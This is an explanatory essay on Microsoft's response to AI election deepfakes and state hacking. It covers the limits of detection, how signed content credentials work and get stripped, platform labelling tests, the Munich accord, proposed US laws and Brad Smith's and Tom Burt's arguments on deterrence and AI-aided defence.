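Iranian operatives found a cheaper way around the same obstacle. They used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write news stories under their names, then offered almost 100 stories to small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) described how OpenAI detected and stopped the effort. But Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said that legitimate outlets had been publishing the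 stories. They were good enough to get past editors, whereas in 2024 the CopyCop writers had left their chatbot instructions in the text.

These midterm figures all date from before the 3 November vote. They show what campaigns and governments made and paid for, but not how voters responded.

### Can anyone tell whether a fake has changed a vote?

Burt wrote that Microsoft had "not observed" AI content swaying audiences, which is a narrower claim than saying it did not sway them. Microsoft could see posts, views and shares, but these do not show whether a viewer changed their mind. People who share a fake may already have agreed with it.

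To measure persuasion, researchers would have to show the fake to a random half of a group of voters and compare how the two halves then voted, or at least how they said they would. If voters were evenly split and the fake shifted support by one percentage point among those who saw it, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each half to detect the shift reliably by the usual statistical standards (fewer if they had asked everyone about their views beforehand). If only one voter in a hundred saw the fake in a real election, the result would move by a hundredth of a percentage point, which no opinion poll could detect. That might still matter in a close race, and one expert told Jackson and Conroy that "a stadium full of people" would decide the US election.

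Microsoft's own findings also suggest that the most effective fakes were in places it wasn't monitoring. Its analysts thought AI audio worked best in phone calls and direct messages, where outsiders rarely encounter it. The data also leaves out any fake that nobody recognised.

Still, Burt's observation has some value. If AI fakes had moved large numbers of voters in 2024, somebody would probably have seen signs of it, and neither Microsoft nor the independent researchers did. The fakes probably had no large effect that year. The evidence can't rule out small effects, and it is a poor guide to 2026, when far more money was behind the fakes.

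AI fakes can do harm without changing votes. The Turing Institute's researchers saw online harassment rise against the people targeted by the British fakes, and feared this would discourage candidates from running again. Women are especially exposed. Cara Hunter, a member of Northern Ireland's legislature, was the victim of AI-generated sexual images during her 2022 campaign, and women standing in Bangladesh's 2024 election faced similar attacks, as Jackson and Conroy recorded. Fakes like these, and attack ads with obviously invented scenes, can hurt a candidate even if every viewer knows they are false. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that political consultants and influencers often make their use of AI obvious or flattering to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations, so a count of successful deceptions would miss the obvious fakes.

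Loss of trust is even harder to measure. It was the most common worry among the experts Jackson and Conroy consulted, though this only reflects their opinions. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to fake a picture of the crowd at one of her rallies. The picture showed a real crowd of thousands, so a database of deepfakes would not include it.

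## What remedies did Burt and Microsoft propose, and how have they fared?

In a September 2020 post, four years before Trump's claim about the Harris crowd, Burt and Horvitz announced one tool to detect deepfakes and another to certify authentic media. They did not expect the detector to work for long. AI that makes deepfakes can keep learning, so they thought it "inevitable" that deepfakes would beat conventional detection. A detector could still help in the short run, including in the election two months away, but in the longer term they wanted publishers to certify their own material.

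### Why detection was a stopgap

The detector, Video Authenticator, estimated the percentage chance that a photo or video had been artificially manipulated. For a video, it could update the estimate on every frame during playback. It looked for the boundary where the fake part of an image blends into the original, and for slight fading or grey tones that a viewer might miss. Those clues help detect a fake face pasted onto a real person. But a video that AI generates from scratch has no such boundary, so a detector that depends on finding one will probably miss the fake.

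Burt and Horvitz admitted that all AI detectors fail at some rate, but they did not publish a rate for theirs. The rate matters a lot when fakes are rare. A hypothetical detector might catch 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flag 5 percent of real videos. If it checked 10,000 videos, 100 of them fake, it would flag 90 fakes and 495 real videos, so about 85 percent of its alarms would be false. If a newsroom instead ran it on 100 videos it already found suspicious, half of them fake, it would flag 45 fakes and only two or three real videos.

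It therefore made sense that Microsoft at first offered the tool only to organisations such as newsrooms and political campaigns. Its partner, the AI Foundation in San Francisco, was to help them understand the tool's limits.

Microsoft kept working on detection. By September 2024, its AI for Good Lab had trained newer detectors on about 200,000 real and AI-made examples, according to *Securing US elections from nation-state adversaries*, Smith's (2024) written testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee. The lab was still collecting samples from the latest AI generators, which fits the prediction that detectors go out of date.

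### How signed media works

To certify a video, the publisher's software computes a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash. The publisher signs the hash with a secret cryptographic key and attaches a certificate, in which a trusted organisation confirms that the key belongs to, say, the BBC. The viewer's software, such as a browser extension, checks the certificate, recalculates the hash from the file it received, and compares it with the signed hash.

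If someone has altered the video, the hashes no longer match and the software can warn the viewer. A forger can compute a new hash but can't sign it as the BBC without the BBC's key. It is much easier to remove the signature, which is stored as metadata alongside the picture and sound. Removing it leaves an ordinary unsigned video. The software then can't help the viewer judge whether the video is genuine, since most genuine videos are unsigned too.

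A valid signature is also "not proof that the content is true", according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study that Horvitz helped lead. The viewer still has to decide whether to trust the signer.

The design came from Horvitz's side of the company, though Burt's election program played a part. At a meeting about the Defending Democracy Program in early 2019, Horvitz showed some deepfakes to the director of a news organisation, who asked what could be done. Horvitz recalled in a February 2021 Microsoft post that he then put the problem to colleagues at Microsoft Research. Microsoft, the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and the New York Times later set up Project Origin to develop the idea for news. Adobe was leading a similar effort to let creators claim authorship of their work. In 2021 the two groups came together in the Coalition for Content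 Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which writes an open technical standard. Its founders were Microsoft, the BBC, Adobe, Arm, Intel and Truepic.

Burt and Horvitz had wanted to certify real journalism, but AI companies now also use C2PA signatures, called Content Credentials, to mark what their models produce. By September 2024, Microsoft was adding them to images from its main consumer image generators, and its social network LinkedIn had begun to display them. Microsoft was also running a pilot that let campaigns and newsrooms sign their own photos and videos.

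A newspaper wants to keep its signature on what it publishes, but someone spreading a fake wants to remove the mark that identifies it as AI-generated. Removing the mark may take no skill. The Decoder, a technology news site, found that videos from OpenAI's Sora generator kept their credentials when saved with the download button but lost them when saved by right-clicking.

### Missing labels

Social media companies often lose the marks even when nobody is trying to remove them. The Washington Post uploaded an AI video to eight platforms, and all of them stripped the credentials, according to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube added a warning, but put it in the video's description, where few viewers would see it.

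The online publication Indicator ran a larger test in October 2025. It published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own AI tools. When Indicator repeated the test in 2026 with more than 200 images and videos, LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67 percent. YouTube labelled about half and TikTok a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 and was the only platform that had not improved.

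Indicator's two tests were relatively easy because both used content from large companies that had promised to mark it, whereas a propagandist can choose a tool that adds no mark. The failures occurred because companies did not add the marks or because platforms discarded or ignored them, and the results do not expose a flaw in the cryptography.

Young and colleagues were more worried about people turning the labels against real media. Suppose someone takes a genuine photograph of a crowd, uses AI to retouch one corner, and posts it with a valid credential recording the edit. If a platform reduces that record to "made with AI", it will discredit a real event. Young and colleagues want viewers to be able to see which part of a picture has changed. They also recommend pairing the signature with an invisible watermark, a faint pattern in the image itself, so that software can still find the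 signed record after someone strips the metadata. But they think ordinary cameras that work offline need special protected hardware to sign images securely enough for high confidence.

The Decoder said it was unclear whether Microsoft would follow this advice itself. According to Indicator, California, the European Union, India, South Korea and Vietnam have approved rules on AI labels or are about to enforce them, so companies will have less choice about labelling in future.

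### The Munich accord

Burt's colleagues led Microsoft's other work on deepfakes. On 16 February 2024, two days after the findings on state hackers, 20 technology companies signed an agreement at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and defence leaders. Brad Smith announced it for Microsoft in *Meeting the moment* (2024). The signatories, who later numbered 27, made eight commitments, including marking AI content, looking for deceptive election fakes on their services, sharing what they learned and educating voters. The accord was voluntary, and the signatories promised only "reasonable precautions", according to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024).

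Aspen Digital lists Burt as a member of its AI Elections Advisory Council, where people from industry, government and civil society exchanged ideas during the US elections. His Aspen profile describes his job at Microsoft but doesn't mention any work he did for the council.

Three months after Munich, policymakers and researchers were already complaining of too little concrete action, CyberScoop reported. A year after the signing, the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, published a fuller assessment, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). It looked at three occasions on which the companies could report their progress. About 85 percent answered a letter from Senator Mark Warner, but fewer than half sent an update for the accord's website, and only 12 of the 27 answered the institute's own questions. On average, the reports covered about two-thirds of the eight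 commitments.

Microsoft was one of six companies that responded all three times, but the Brennan Center took the companies' claims at face value because the accord gave outsiders no way to check them. Smith told the Senate that Microsoft had trained more than 4,700 people in 23 countries and that its awareness campaigns outside the United States had reached over 350 million, but these figures don't show whether anyone became harder to fool.

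### Smith's requests to Congress

In July 2024 Smith also asked for new laws in *Protecting the public from abusive AI-generated content*, the foreword to a Microsoft white paper. That September he put two of his three requests to the Senate again and replaced the third, on sexual images, with a bill on election ads. Burt's signed posts do not mention these proposals. The table compares them with the closest bills in the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* from the American law firm Steptoe, updated on 3 August 2026.

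| What Smith asked for | Closest federal bills | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A "deepfake fraud statute" that prosecutors could use against AI scams | AI Fraud Deterrence Act; AI Fraud Accountability Act | Introduced |
| A duty on AI providers to label synthetic content with provenance tools | AI Transparency in Elections Act, which covers only election communications | Introduced |
| Laws on child sexual abuse and non-consensual intimate images that cover AI | TAKE IT DOWN Act, on intimate images | Law since May 2025 |
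| A ban on deceptive AI content about federal candidates | Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Introduced |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish such images and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. A broader bill that would make platforms remove other unauthorised deepfakes passed a Senate committee in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). States have moved faster on elections, and about 30 already had laws similar to a proposed federal ban on fraudulent AI campaign ads, according to *US Lawmakers Propose Ban on Deceptive AI Campaign Ads* (2026).

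The election bill that Smith endorsed might not have stopped many of the 2026 attack ads. It covers "materially deceptive" content and exempts satire, and a campaign could argue that an obviously invented scene deceives nobody. American law also has little power over propagandists in Moscow or Tehran, who were Burt's main concern.

### Burt's case for deterrence

In Microsoft's October 2024 post, Burt argued that countries need to deter attacks by foreign governments in two ways, by blocking intrusions and by punishing them. Diplomats had spent years agreeing norms of behaviour in cyberspace, but in his view these norms "lack meaningful consequence for their violation", and state attacks had kept growing in volume and aggression. He concluded that companies should improve their defences while governments penalise the most harmful attacks.

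The ransomware figures in the same post support the argument for doing both. Microsoft saw 2.75 times as many ransomware attacks as the year before, but the number that succeeded in locking the victim's files fell threefold. Defenders were apparently stopping more attacks without discouraging the attackers. But Burt did not say what the penalties should be or how severe, so it is hard to judge whether his plan would work.

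A government that wants to punish an attack has to know who was responsible, and Burt's own examples show that this can be difficult. He wrote that Russia seemed to have outsourced some of its spying to criminals, and that a suspected criminal group had broken into at least 50 Ukrainian military devices in June 2024. Without knowing whether the group was working for Moscow, a government could sanction Russia for an attack it didn't sponsor, or punish only the group's members and leave their sponsor alone.

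The attacker's purpose can be just as unclear. Smith told the Senate that an Iranian group had got into an account at a county government in a closely contested US state. Microsoft did not know whether the intrusion was related to the election, because the group had been trying passwords on many targets. Attempted election interference would justify a much heavier penalty than routine spying.

Penalties can also provoke retaliation, so governments may choose mild ones that an intelligence service can accept as a routine part of its work. In September 2024, the United States sanctioned Russians over election interference, yet a month later Burt still expected Russian activity to increase before the vote. This is weak evidence against deterrence, since one round of sanctions had little time to work and did not cover every group, but it suggests that Burt needed to explain what stronger measures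 would look like. Penalties for espionage are especially awkward because the governments that would impose them also spy.

One embarrassing objection concerned Microsoft's own security. Earlier in 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, had blamed failures at the company for a break-in that let Chinese hackers read American officials' email. That June Smith told a House committee that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised, and he promised to make security part of employees' performance reviews (Smith, 2024, *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*). When he asked for a deepfake law the following month, The Washington Times (2024) mentioned the request alongside the company's "multiplying failures" to protect its customers.

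Burt's post mentions the Secure Future Initiative, Microsoft's programme to improve its security, but not the board's criticism. That criticism suggests that Microsoft could prevent some state attacks by fixing its own products, without waiting for governments to punish the attackers. It does not refute Burt's argument, which already calls for better defence.

### Keeping computing from hackers

In June 2023 Burt said that companies should keep computing power from "the bad actors" and referred readers to a white paper from Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. He did not give its title, but he probably meant *Governing AI*, published on 25 May 2023. In that paper Microsoft proposed that governments license the most powerful AI models and the data centres that train or run them. For sensitive uses, data centre operators would have to know who their customers were, as banks do. They might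 also report very large training runs to a regulator and help enforce export controls.

Licensing large training runs might stop a hostile group from building its own GPT-4, but it would do little to stop hackers who use ordinary accounts, such as the five groups reported in February 2024. Customer checks would address that problem more directly, though an American licence would not bind DeepSeek's Chinese developer.

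Congress has not adopted the plan. Bills to restrict exports of advanced AI chips were still only proposals in August 2026, according to Steptoe.

### AI for defenders

Burt was more hopeful about what AI could do for defence. In June 2023 he told Microsoft's interviewer that an AI algorithm had detected Russian data-wiping software in Ukraine and stopped it from being installed. He also passed on a claim from Microsoft's security team that Security Copilot would cut some response times from days to hours. That October, in the post introducing the Digital Defense Report, he forecast that AI-powered defence would, over the coming years, help reverse the rise in cyberattacks.

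A year later the rise had not reversed. Besides the increase in ransomware, Microsoft's October 2024 post reported that daily traffic from tech scams, in which fraudsters often pose as technical support, had risen from 7,000 to 100,000. Burt now described AI's benefits to defenders as still "in its early days" and the outlook as "potentially optimistic". The drop in completed ransomware attacks is the best support for his view, but the post doesn't attribute it to AI.

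The 2025 and 2026 editions, published after Burt's last post, placed more emphasis on how AI was helping attackers. None of this disproves the forecast, which said only that AI would help defenders in "the coming years". The number of attacks is also a poor test, because hackers can automate millions of attempts that all fail. A better test would measure how many attacks succeed and how much damage they do, and would separate the effect of AI from that of other defences.
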